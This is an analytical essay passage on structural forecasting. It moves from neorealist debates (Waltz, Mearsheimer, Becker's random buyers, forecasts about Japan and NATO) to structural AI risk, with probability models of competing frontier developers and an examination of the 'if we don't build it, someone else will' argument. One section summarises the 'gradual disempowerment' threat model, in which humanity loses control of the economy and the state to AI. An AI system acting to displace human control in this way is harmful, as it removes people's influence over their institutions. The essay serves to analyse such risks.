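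Realists who assume that states are usually rational do not have this problem, because they can use one theory for both policies and outcomes and treat foolish decisions as exceptions. But they have to show that the exceptions are rare. Waltz and Mearsheimer's underlying disagreement is about whether we can still predict outcomes if foolish decisions are not rare. Waltz thinks we can, and Mearsheimer doubts it.

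### Random buyers

Economics offers a good reason to side with Waltz here. Critics had long complained that households buy on impulse or out of habit instead of weighing their purchases as economists assume. Becker's 1962 article *Conducta irracional y teoría económica* (the title of the Spanish translation) showed that this matters less for markets than one might think, because a large group of irrational households will still tend to buy less of a good when it becomes relatively more expensive.

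Suppose that each buyer has 100 to spend on tea and coffee, which both cost 1 a unit. A buyer who spends it all can get 100 units of tea, 100 units of coffee, or any mix that adds up to 100. Economists call these options the budget line. Each buyer picks a point on the line at random, with every point equally likely. Individual purchases of tea therefore range from 0 to 100 units, and the average across a large group will be about 50 units.

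Now the price of tea doubles to 2. Nobody can afford more than 50 units any more, so purchases range from 0 to 50 and average about 25. The buyers still choose at random, without thinking about the price, but the most they can buy has halved.

We still cannot predict what any one buyer will do. If every buyer picks afresh after the price change, a given buyer has a one in four chance of ending up with more tea than before, but the average still falls by half.

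Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the points on the line need not be equally likely. If buyers have income *I* and spend an average share *a* of it on a good with price *p*, then their average purchase is:

average purchase = *aI*/*p*

Becker's buyers spend an average of half their income on tea, so they buy an average of 50 units at the old price and 25 at the new one. If they mostly preferred coffee and spent an average of 30% on tea, they would buy 30 and 15. Average purchases fall whatever the distribution of choices, as long as the price change does not alter the average share of income spent on tea.

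In his own version, Becker raises the buyers' income along with the price so that they can still afford the old average purchase. This separates the effect of the price from the effect of being poorer. In our example, they would need 150 to buy 50 units of tea at 2 and 50 of coffee at 1. Tea purchases would then range from 0 to 75 and average 37.5, still below the old average of 50.

He also considers buyers who never change their habits unless they have to. With an income of 150, the half who used to buy up to 50 units of tea can carry on as before, so they don't react to the price at all. The other half averaged 75 units and can no longer afford their old purchases. Since 75 is now the most anyone can buy, their average will almost certainly fall, and so will the whole group's.

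Becker writes that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" (quoted in Sundstrom 2014). Sundstrom warns against reading too much into this. The claim is true if it means that buyers as a group will buy less of a good when its price rises. It does not follow that the market gives people what they most want, and when buyers choose at random it plainly does not. A structural forecast can likewise be right about the direction of a change without being right about anything else.

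Becker himself points out that falling purchases cannot show whether households are rational, because both rational and irrational ones would produce them. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* goes further and argues that his model gives economists only a weak defence of rationality. It surveys six experiments that use his random buyers as the alternative to rational ones, and researchers must look at individual choices to run such experiments. By the same reasoning, correctly predicting that a balance of power will form does not show why any of the governments acted as it did.

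Becker's model shows that unpredictable behaviour can produce predictable outcomes. Yet it supports Fearon as well as Waltz. We should expect any given buyer to take about 50 units of tea before the price rise and about 25 afterwards. Becker says that each household's expected demand falls as the price rises, even though many households' actual purchases do not. The theory of the market therefore implies something about each buyer, but too imprecisely to help much in predicting a single purchase.

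### A thousand buyers and three buyers

Becker's result also needs many buyers who choose independently of one another. We can see why by calculating the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from their average. For one random buyer at the old price, it is 100/√12, or about 29 units of tea. For the average of *n* independent buyers, it is:

standard deviation of the average ≈ 29/√*n*

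With 1,000 buyers this is about 0.9, so the average will nearly always lie between 48 and 52. With three buyers it is about 17, and an average of 35 or 65 would not be unusual. If the price of tea doubles and everyone picks again, there is practically no chance that 1,000 buyers will buy more tea than before, but three buyers will do so about 9% of the time. The theory is still useful for a group of three, but someone relying on it would sometimes get even the direction of the change wrong.

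The number of great powers in Waltz's theory is much closer to three than to 1,000, and so is the number of frontier developers. Becker's model therefore cannot support a theory of their outcomes if their individual choices really are hard to predict. Some of these actors also have far more influence than others. In Mearsheimer's account of 1941, the fate of Europe depended heavily on whether one country could hold out until winter, and the decisions of a dozen smaller countries could not have offset the result.

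States do not choose independently either. Waltz thought that they imitate one another, and imitation weakens the averaging even in a large group. Suppose that the purchases of any two buyers have a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always move together. The standard deviation of the average then stays above 14 no matter how many buyers there are, because they tend to err in the same direction. Great powers can also offset one another. If France arms, Britain may decide that it doesn't have to, which would make their combined effort steadier than either's alone. To know which effect is stronger, we need to know something about how governments respond to each other, which is part of what a theory of foreign policy is meant to explain.

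Tea and armies also differ in how the constraint works. The price rise changes the average by making some purchases impossible. An article on Econlib, a website about economics, points out that Becker's defence works only when a constraint directly changes the set of available choices. Germany's growing power made it more dangerous for Britain to stay disarmed in 1935, but not impossible. A government that ignored the danger and picked its defence budget at random would have been no more likely to arm in 1935 than in 1925. Structure can affect governments through danger only if enough of them notice the danger and care about it, or if the careless ones suffer for it and then change or disappear.

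The economist Israel Kirzner raised a similar objection to Becker at the time. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) recounts that Kirzner pointed out that Becker's buyers take prices as given. Somebody has to set those prices, and the Econlib article reports Kirzner's view that at least some people must act purposefully for a market to reach equilibrium. Buyers in a big market can leave that to others, but great powers cannot, because they largely create the situation they face.

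### How much of Waltz's division survives

Fearon and Elman have shown that Waltz cannot separate outcomes from policies as sharply as he sometimes wanted to. States produce outcomes through their actions, so a theory that predicts an outcome also implies something about what states are likely to do. By 1996 Waltz had more or less conceded this, since he accepted that his theory can help answer some questions about foreign policy. Waltz can still maintain that his theory does not explain differences between states in the same position. Neorealism makes the same forecast for two such states, and anyone who wants to know why one armed and the other waited needs facts that the theory leaves out. Neoclassical realists, a later group of scholars, have tried to supply them.

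Mearsheimer has not shown that a theory must predict behaviour to predict outcomes, and Becker's buyers prove that it need not. But his objection is strong for a system with a few powerful states that watch one another and sometimes act foolishly, which is the case where Waltz most needed an answer. Waltz's best defence is that the pressure on such states is often strong enough to make most of them respond eventually. He would have to support this with evidence about how states have behaved.

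Mearsheimer also thinks that Waltz's theory should be able to predict what sensible states will do, though not what reckless ones will do. On that view, an analyst in 1935 could have said that Britain would arm if its government understood the danger and was free to act on it. That forecast would have been useful, but the analyst would still have needed to find out whether Baldwin's government met both conditions.

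## How structural predictions about states have fared

Waltz made several forecasts in the 1990s, and enough time has passed to check them. He expected Japan to become a great power with nuclear weapons and NATO to fade away now that the Soviet Union was gone. His forecast about the whole system was that other states would eventually form a new balance of power against the United States.

### Japan's nuclear inhibitions

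In 1993 Japan had the world's second-largest economy and a constitution that restricted its armed forces to self-defence. Waltz thought this combination could not last. Countries with the economies of great powers had always become great powers, some of them reluctantly, so he called a refusal to become one a "structural anomaly". Waltz repeated the forecast in 2000, pointing to China's growing military budget, the nuclear weapons of Japan's neighbours and doubts about American protection. He expected these pressures to make Japan enlarge its conventional forces and add nuclear ones. Its reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons came from the Second World War, and he thought it would fade as memories of the war did.

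The conventional half of this forecast has done well. In 2022 the Japanese government decided to raise defence-related spending to 2% of GDP by fiscal 2027, and it reached that level in fiscal 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike in security documents revision* (2026). The government plans to publish revised versions of its three main security documents in December 2026, years ahead of schedule. Brookings' *Japan's national security* attributes the early revision to a security environment that has worsened continuously since 2022, which is the kind of cause Waltz had in mind.

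The nuclear half of the forecast has not come true. Thirty-three years later, Japan still has no nuclear weapons and adheres to its Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which bar possessing them, producing them or allowing them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in October 2026 that the government upheld the principles but that there was room to discuss their wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). In November, Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that the government was considering an exception to the third principle. The exception would draw on a 2010 statement in which the then foreign minister discussed a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons. It would make Japan rely more openly on American weapons, whereas Waltz expected Japan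 to build its own.

Domestic politics also seems to have affected the timing. In April 2026 the Japanese government began to allow exports of lethal weapons in principle, and it may now remove a reference to the non-nuclear principles from its export rules. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) reports a Japanese official's explanation that the wording dates from a coalition with Komeito, a party that was cautious about arms exports. The ruling party's new partner wants to review the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, and Takaichi argued for changing it long before becoming prime minister. Earlier Japanese leaders had left the ban alone while China grew stronger over several decades.

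Waltz's prediction that Japan would build nuclear weapons doesn't seem to have been merely early. A Japanese child who was ten in 1945 would be 91 in 2026, so if personal memories of the war were what held Japan back, they should have lost most of their force by now.

Waltz also hedged by writing that Japan might arm itself "whether or not openly". He added that staying months or moments away from a nuclear capability suited Japan well, because this protected the country without unduly alarming its neighbours. A Japan with declared weapons, secret weapons or none could therefore fit some part of what he wrote. He also cited Japanese officials who had indicated that Japan would build a nuclear force if it stopped trusting American protection. That claim is easier to test, but only with a measure of Japan's trust that doesn't depend on whether it has built the bomb.

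### NATO and America's folly

Waltz expected NATO to dwindle and ultimately disappear because he thought an alliance needed an enemy. NATO had 16 members when he published this forecast in 1993, and 32 by 2024. In *NATO Expansion*, Waltz lists two charges that critics made against realism, that NATO had survived and that no new balance of power had formed.

His main reply, in the 2000 article, is that realists were wrong about NATO because they underestimated "America's folly", not because their theory failed to comprehend international politics. The folly was expanding the alliance, which he thought would alienate Russia for no good reason. He blamed the expansion partly on domestic politics. President Clinton needed a foreign policy success and gave major speeches on expansion in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which had many voters of East European descent. American arms makers also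 hoped to sell weapons to the new members.

Waltz also claimed that his forecast had come true "in a basic sense", because NATO no longer had anyone to defend its members against. This is unconvincing, since he had predicted that NATO would end, not that its purpose would change.

Waltz's appeal to American folly is more defensible, because it fits his view that a state without serious rivals can do as it likes for a while. But the United States already had no serious rival in 1993, so by his own reasoning he had little basis then for a confident forecast about an alliance that depended on American policy. His explanation therefore protects the theory by conceding that he should not have made the forecast. If he blamed folly whenever American policy surprised him and credited the theory whenever it did not, nothing the United States did could refute the theory.

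One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the explanation led to new forecasts that could have been wrong, and it did lead to some. Waltz wrote in 2000 that NATO expansion was pushing Russia towards China, and the two countries have since become much closer. He also suggested that mounting troubles might halt expansion, but NATO kept growing. Finland and Sweden joined after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which at least fits the older realist idea that states ally against a threat. This record is modest, but it can be judged because Waltz made forecasts instead of only calling the policy foolish after the event.

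### A balance of power with no date

Waltz admitted that theory could not predict when the new balance of power would form. He thought it was delayed because the end of the Cold War had left only one great power, while earlier great wars had left several, which could quickly form a new balance.

A forecast like this is hard to refute because no particular year can prove it wrong. If no balance has formed by 2010, a defender can say it will take longer, and can say the same in 2050. A long wait is still evidence against the forecast, but its strength depends on how soon the balance was expected.

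Japan's nuclear weapons make a clearer example, since there is no dispute about whether they have appeared. Suppose that one forecaster in 1993 gave Japan a 10% chance of building them in each year that it had not yet done so, a second gave it 2%, and a third was sure that it never would. They would have given these probabilities of Japan still having none after 33 years:

- 10% a year: 0.9³³ ≈ 3%
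- 2% a year: 0.98³³ ≈ 51%
- never: 100%

The absence of a Japanese bomb therefore favours "never" over the 10% forecast by about 32 to 1, but favours it over the 2% forecast by only about 2 to 1. Someone who says "sooner or later" could mean either figure. Waltz wrote that countries have risen to the rank their resources allow "sooner or later, usually sooner", which suggests he expected a fairly short wait.

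A forecast doesn't need a date if it states a condition. In 1988 Waltz wrote that the Cold War would last as long as the structure of postwar international politics did, and he later said it had ended exactly as his theory led one to expect. His forecast would have failed if the superpowers had made peace while both still existed. Many historians think they largely did so in 1989 and 1990, before the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, so his success is less clear than he suggested.

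We can also estimate a rough deadline from Waltz's claim that a world with one great power is the least durable international configuration. The world with two lasted about 46 years, from 1945 to 1991. If a world with one is less durable, it should end before about 2037. Waltz never gave this date, and a single earlier case is thin evidence for it, but his claim would be hard to reconcile with an American lead that no one had seriously challenged by 2050.

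It would also count against him if the states most able to balance had spent decades cutting their forces and relying more on the United States. China, which he named as a candidate, has not done this. He thought its economy could go on growing by 7 to 9% a year for another decade or more, and it grew at least that fast over the next ten years. Anyone could check this forecast in 2010 because it had a figure and a period. But he based it on an economic trend, not on his theory. It is harder to say whether China's rise has restored a balance, because he doesn't specify in his article how strong a rival has to be.

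### Three centuries of European history

Historians can check how often threatened states balanced in the past. In 1994 Paul Schroeder published a study of about 300 years of European politics and concluded that neorealism did not fit the record. He found that threatened states often did something other than balance. Some hid, for example by staying neutral. Others tried what he called transcending, or rising above the conflict through law or a common institution, and many bandwagoned.

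Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman go through many of these cases in the 1995 exchange of letters. During a crisis in 1785, small German states that could not stop Prussia or Austria by force appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own. Most states did not balance against France between 1600 and 1713, and the Dutch negotiated with it in the hope of gaining part of the Spanish Netherlands. After Peter the Great defeated Sweden, smaller powers sided with Russia, mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire.

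In 2000 Waltz called it a "numerical fallacy" to think that his theory would be wrong if states bandwagoned more often than they balanced. He expected only that major states would tend to balance when they had to. He has a point about small states, because a balance can form without them. But a forecaster needs to know beforehand when a major state has to balance. If we decide this afterwards from which states balanced, the claim can never be wrong.

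The Elmans conceded that Schroeder's evidence was a problem for Waltz's theory, but denied that it damaged neorealism in general. They argued that most states in these cases were still responding sensibly to their situation. Waltz expected balancing to go wrong when there were several great powers, since each might leave the balancing to the others. Another neorealist, Robert Gilpin, expected long periods in which one state dominated and the rest did not dare challenge it. The Elmans added that scholars should keep Waltz's theory until someone produces a better one, and meanwhile find out where it applies.

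Schroeder replied that they had made neorealism impossible to refute with historical evidence and therefore useless for explaining history. His verdict was "not even wrong," a phrase he borrowed from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

This is somewhat unfair to the Elmans. They had already accepted that domestic politics clearly drove England's entry into the Nine Years War, and that neorealism would be undermined if domestic influences outweighed external ones in many cases. But Schroeder's complaint applies to anyone who chooses a version of neorealism only after seeing what happened. Waltz's theory is easier to refute than the broad approach the Elmans were defending, and Schroeder's evidence weakened it more.

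### Degeneration, explanation and ideal types

In 1997 the political scientist John Vasquez generalized this complaint, calling realism a degenerating research programme. This is Lakatos's term for a series of related theories whose changes only explain away failures. Vasquez saw the many new theories realists had produced since 1979 as a symptom of degeneration.

Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, objected that Vasquez had misstated Lakatos's criteria and confused neorealism with the claim that balancing is a common foreign policy. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, agreed that Vasquez had distorted Lakatos, and argued that explanation, not prediction, is "the ultimate criterion of good theory". In his view, facts cannot simply falsify a theory, because what we count as a fact depends partly on our theories, and test results are always open to question. E-International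 Relations quotes a stronger statement, in which Waltz credits Lakatos with demolishing the idea that we can test theories "by pitting them against facts".

A theory can explain things without predicting them. Geologists can explain why earthquakes happen along a fault, but they can't say when the next one will happen. Still, it is easy to find an explanation once we know the result, as the appeal to folly shows, and making a prediction beforehand is one of the few protections against this. Someone choosing a policy also needs to know what is likely to happen next. Waltz's standard may be reasonable for judging a theory, but a theory that meets it gives us no reason to trust forecasts made with that theory.

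Jackson, in *The Conduct of Inquiry in International Relations*, defends Waltz differently. On Jackson's reading, Waltz never meant his theory to yield point predictions about what particular states would do. Jackson treats the theory as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model that helps a scholar make sense of a complicated case. Where the case differs from the model, the scholar looks for other causes. Jackson calls this approach analyticism.

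Suppose a physicist calculates that a ball would travel 40 metres in a vacuum, and it lands after 35. The five-metre difference shows the effect of the air and doesn't refute the calculation. Similarly, if alliances in a model end when their enemies disappear, we can look for something outside the model that kept NATO going. Waltz thought it was American policy.

But the physicist can calculate the 40 metres before anyone throws the ball, and can measure air resistance separately. Waltz's theory gives no such figure for how long an alliance should last after its enemy is gone. Banks and O'Mahoney (2010) also argue that Waltz's 1979 book does not support Jackson's account of analyticism. Jackson's defence is also hard to reconcile with the Elmans' 1995 letter, in which they held that Waltz's predictions were the part of his theory that evidence could refute. And if the theory makes no predictions,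 Waltz's supporters can't count the end of the Cold War as a success for it. Jackson offers a good way to use the theory in studying past cases, but he doesn't explain away the forecasts that Waltz himself made about Japan and NATO.

### Making a structural forecast checkable

These disputes would have been easier to settle if the forecasts had stated an outcome, a period, a comparison case and a result that would count against them. The forecast that Japan would build nuclear weapons lacked most of this, but it could have had all of it:

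| What the forecast needs | What Waltz wrote | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A stated outcome | Japan adds nuclear forces, "whether or not openly" | Japan tests or declares a nuclear weapon |
| A period | As memories of the war fade | By the end of 2025 |
| A comparison case | None for the effect of American protection | A similar ally that still trusts American protection does not build one |
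| A result that counts against it | None | Japan loses trust in American protection and still has no declared weapon by then |

The comparison case is the easiest part of a test to forget. Japan's defence spending rose as China grew stronger, but the United States has also pressed its allies to spend more. To separate these causes, we would have to compare Japan with an ally that has no growing rival nearby. If that ally's spending had risen just as fast, China's growth would be a poor explanation for Japan's increase.

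A forecast can meet all four conditions and still be only probable. If it gives an outcome a 70% chance, one failure proves little, and we would need a record of many such forecasts to judge them. Such a record is difficult to build for great powers, because there are few of them and their circumstances change slowly.

The claim that competition will lower safety effort across the AI field also needs to be stated in a form that can be checked. One version might be that frontier developers will together spend a smaller share of their research budgets on safety in 2028 than in 2026, and that the share will fall less where one rule binds all the competitors. The forecast would fail if the share rose while competition stayed just as intense, even if one company closed its safety team.

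## What a forecast for the whole field implies about one developer

Frontier developers could together spend a smaller share of their budgets on safety in 2028 than in 2026 even if one of them doubled its share. How much we can infer about one developer from a forecast about the field depends on which of four claims the forecaster is making, and writers on structural AI risk often make several at once.

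An outcome claim is a claim that a system tends towards a certain result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a very broad one, arguing that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary, incremental progress in AI, without any AI system plotting to take over. These institutions now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the institutions need human work to run. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, companies would need people much less. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, and rich AI companies could lobby it to keep things that way.

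Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces, and a harsher one, in which they struggle to afford basic necessities. We could accept either forecast without knowing which companies would hand control to AI first.

An insensitivity claim is that changing one actor's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from such an assumption but limit it to "many situations". In a footnote to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone equate the idea with what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, roughly one that has the same outcome whichever agents carry it out.

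A typical-conduct claim is a prediction that most actors in a given position will behave in a certain way. Kulveit and colleagues come close to making one when they expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that let AI decide. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger (2023) likewise expects structural incentives to push AI developers towards less caution. Both are claims about pressure, and they become claims about typical conduct only if most companies give in to it.

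A named-actor claim is that a particular developer or government will do a particular thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one about Anthropic itself. The company promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. A forecaster would have to judge how far to trust this promise, but it is at least about a single company, which could break it.

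Kulveit and colleagues combine several of these claims when they write that those who resist the pressure to replace humans "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They may be right, but each claim needs its own evidence, as an imagined field of ten developers shows.

If one of ten developers is reckless and the other nine are careful, a dangerous release may be very likely. The outcome claim is true in that case, but the insensitivity claim is false, because stopping the reckless developer would remove the risk. If two of the ten are certain to release a dangerous model and the other eight never would, changing any one developer's mind leaves the risk at 100%. The insensitivity claim is true here even though most developers behave well, so we can't infer from it that dangerous conduct is typical. Even if eight of the ten cut their testing, OpenAI may be one of the two that don't.

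The overall result can even be the opposite of what most companies chose, through Waltz's mechanism of selection. Suppose that eight of ten banks keep people in charge of lending, while the other two let AI decide, offer cheaper loans and gradually take all the customers. AI would then make all the industry's lending decisions, although most of the original banks had chosen to keep people in charge.

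Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example of the 2018 Uber crash shows that a harm can have structural causes and still depend on one actor. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Despite this pressure, the victim might well have lived if one team had left the brake on. An insensitivity claim may still have been true of the broader risk that some company's self-driving car would kill somebody in those years.

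### Ten developers with a 20% chance each

Suppose that each of ten frontier developers has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model in the next year, and that they decide independently of one another. By a dangerous model we might mean one that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The chance that none of them releases one is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

chance of at least one dangerous release = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

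A forecast of a dangerous release somewhere in the field is probably right, but anyone who predicts that a particular developer will be responsible will be wrong four times out of five.

If one developer is certain to abstain and the other nine carry on as before, the risk falls to 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The drop is 2.7 percentage points, which is the chance that this developer would have been the only one to release a dangerous model (0.2 × 0.8⁹). In every other case, either it would not have released one or another developer would have too.

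With only two developers, the risk starts at 36% and falls to 20% if one of them abstains. The insensitivity claim, which was nearly true with ten developers, is now clearly false, even though each developer is as dangerous as before. Anyone who makes the claim about AI should therefore say how many developers could plausibly cause the harm in question. Dozens of companies may be able to build a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but perhaps only three or four could build the world's most capable model.

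The claim also applies only when a single actor changes. The risk falls to 67% if five of the ten abstain, 36% if eight do, and zero if all ten do. Similarly, the 2023 essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a long-lasting, effectively enforced global pause on frontier AI development could reduce risk significantly, but that a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have "more ambiguous impacts".

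Even with ten developers, a reduction of 2.7 percentage points may be a lot. If a dangerous release would kill a million people, cutting its probability by that much saves about 27,000 lives on average. "About the same" compares the reduction with the whole risk. When that risk is enormous, a small fraction of it can still matter more than almost anything else a company does.

### Other ways to reach 89%

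Someone who knows only that the field's risk is 89% can't work backwards to the ten equal developers. Very different fields have the same total:

| What produces the 89% | Chance for a given developer | Risk if one developer abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers decide independently | 20% each | 87% |
| One developer is reckless | 89% for that one, 0% for the rest | 0% if the reckless one abstains, otherwise 89% |
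| All ten always do the same thing | 89% each | 89% |
| There is room for only one release, and any of the ten would make it | 8.9% each | 89% |

In the bottom row, the ten developers are like applicants for a single job. At most one gets the job, and if one applicant withdraws, another takes it.

The table also shows that the outcome claim implies a minimum for the developers' average chance of releasing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one of them releases such a model can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances, however their decisions are connected. If that chance is 89%, the ten separate chances must add up to at least 89%, an average of at least 8.9% per developer. This minimum puts a number on Fearon's argument that a general tendency needs somebody to act on it.

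The 8.9% is only a minimum for the average, so a given developer could still be at zero. If we also know that the ten decide independently, the average is at most 20%. A forecaster who knew this and nothing else about the developers could put the chance for one picked at random somewhere between 8.9% and 20%. That range is some help to a safety institute in deciding how many inspectors it needs, but not in deciding which company to inspect first.

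Real developers don't decide independently. They hire from the same pool of researchers, follow the same benchmarks and raise money from some of the same investors. Suppose that in half of all years investors are impatient and each developer has a 35% chance of a dangerous release, and that in the other half they are relaxed and the chance is 5%. The average is still 20%, but the risk for the field is about 69% instead of 89%, because the dangerous releases are concentrated in the impatient years. If one developer abstains, the risk falls to about 67%. If all ten always do the same thing, the field's risk is 20%, and it stays at 20% if one abstains.

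But the effect of stopping one developer depends on why the developers' decisions are correlated. If all ten are responding to investors, stopping one has no effect on the rest. If nine copy the tenth, persuading the tenth to abstain removes the risk. The correlation could be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to test whether the insensitivity claim is true.

### When the other developers react

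So far, the nine other developers have not reacted to the one that abstained. They might instead become more reckless as they compete for its customers and best researchers. If each of the nine goes from a 20% chance to 22%, the overall risk returns to 89%, so the abstention hasn't reduced it.

The other nine developers might also become more careful, since they have one fewer competitor and regulators can point to a company that held back. If each one's risk falls from 20% to 15%, the overall risk drops to 77%, a much bigger change than the abstaining developer could have made on its own.

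With ten developers, small reactions by the others can outweigh the direct effect of one developer abstaining. A rise of two percentage points in each rival's chance of a dangerous release is enough to cancel that effect, and no outsider could estimate a developer's chance that precisely. Game-theoretic race models are one way to predict how rivals will react.

Some actors have said how they would react to others. Robert Work said the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did, which implies that restraint on one side makes restraint on the other more likely. Anthropic also makes a conditional promise in its policy. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay its own models if necessary.

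The word "all" makes this promise much weaker in our example, because the condition would not be met if one of Anthropic's nine rivals abstained and the other eight carried on. Anthropic does promise that if a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. One careful developer might therefore lead Anthropic to improve its safeguards without slowing it down.

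### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Developers have used the insensitivity claim as a reason to keep building. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially is unrealistic, because if one company refused to build it, its rivals would do so "nearly as fast". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company could slow development on its own without regulators.

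People made arguments of this kind long before AI. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who is about to take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if the job stays open. Glover observes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since there will always be another candidate. Most of us would not take the excuse seriously from them, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for someone who judges actions only by their consequences.

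For the argument to show that building a dangerous model does no harm, four things have to be true:

1. Another developer will build the model if this one does not.
2. The other developer will do so about as soon.
3. Its model will be at least as dangerous.
4. Abstaining would have no other effects that matter.

A single job is the easiest case, because a laboratory that wants one chemist will hire one no matter which candidate withdraws. This is the bottom row of the table, where the risk stays at 89% whichever developer abstains. A release is usually different, because one company's dangerous model doesn't stop another company from releasing its own. If ten developers each have a 20% chance of a dangerous release, we should expect two on average. If one developer abstains and nobody reacts, we should expect 1.8. If each release would let criminals defraud a thousand people, the abstention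 spares 200 people on average, even though the chance of at least one release barely changes.

Glover explains this difference by distinguishing absolute thresholds from discrimination thresholds. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate with one vote more than the rest wins everything, and an extra vote for someone who is already winning changes nothing. A power shortage has a discrimination threshold, which is the point at which people begin to notice an effect. Someone who leaves a heater on might lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second, which is real but too short for anyone to notice.

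Glover thinks it is a mistake to count such small harms as zero, and illustrates this with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit leaves believing he has harmed nobody. But the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people.

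How much harm a second dangerous AI release adds depends on the kind of harm. If the first release revealed how to build a devastating weapon, a second might add very little. If each release caused its own frauds or accidents, the harm would add up, and a developer could not excuse its share by pointing to the others. The argument that someone else will build the model anyway is therefore more persuasive for a single, irreversible disaster than for the harms that AI models cause every day.

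### Whether the field is safer with a careful developer in it

Anthropic's policy contains a stronger argument than Amodei's. Anthropic writes that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards. The least careful companies would then determine how fast everyone moved, and the careful ones would find it harder to carry on useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

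The argument that developers are interchangeable doesn't fit well with the argument that the field is safer with Anthropic in it. The first implies that the world would lose nothing if Anthropic stopped developing AI, but if the second is true, a single developer's conduct matters a great deal and it is false that outcomes are insensitive to it. Someone could consistently believe that AI will arrive at about the same time whatever Anthropic does, but in a safer form if Anthropic takes part. That person could not also claim that how Anthropic builds its models makes no difference.

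To see how Anthropic's argument might work, suppose one of the ten developers is more careful than the rest, with a 10% chance of a dangerous release against 20% for each of the others. The field's risk is then about 88%. If the careful developer leaves and nobody reacts, the risk falls to 87%, because even a careful developer adds some danger. But if its departure raises each rival's chance from 20% to 21%, the risk is back at 88%. A rise of two points would make the risk higher than it was before the developer left. Losing a company's safety research could plausibly have an effect of that size.

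It is about as easy to imagine the departure leading each rival to take one point less risk, which would lower the field's risk to 85%. So the case for staying depends on whether nine other companies would become slightly more reckless or slightly more careful. Anthropic's policy gives reasons to expect more recklessness but no measurement. The company could still be right, but its strong financial interest in the answer gives outsiders good reason to want better evidence than its opinion.

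Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic and led the work on the new version of the policy, defends it in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks that slowing down might be a good idea if other developers could be relied on to do the same, which he doesn't find plausible, or if it made the rest of the world take notice. But he sees a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk from its models is low, yet can't convince others that it is high. He expects Anthropic to be in this zone for a long time, and fears that a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone to warn others could one day be the best option, but he doesn't want to be committed to it in advance.

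### Timing, safeguards and example

Amodei concedes with the phrase "nearly as fast" that abstaining would cause some delay, and a delay can be valuable. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that researchers find a safeguard against the danger or that a government makes one compulsory. If the next developer is three months behind, there is about a 6% chance (1 − 0.98³) that the safeguard comes first. But the delay could be harmful if that developer is much more careless and uses the time to take the lead. We would need to know who is in second place to judge which outcome is more likely, and a forecast about the field does not include that.

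The argument also leaves out how safely a company builds. In 2018 Uber's engineers could have truthfully said that if Uber didn't develop self-driving cars, other companies would. That would have been a reason to stay in the business, but not to switch off the emergency brake. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests that the engineers may have rationalised their decision by telling themselves it wouldn't make much difference. The decision did make a difference to the victim. Similarly, an AI developer may be right that a rival would soon build an equally capable model, but that doesn't excuse releasing its own before finishing the tests.

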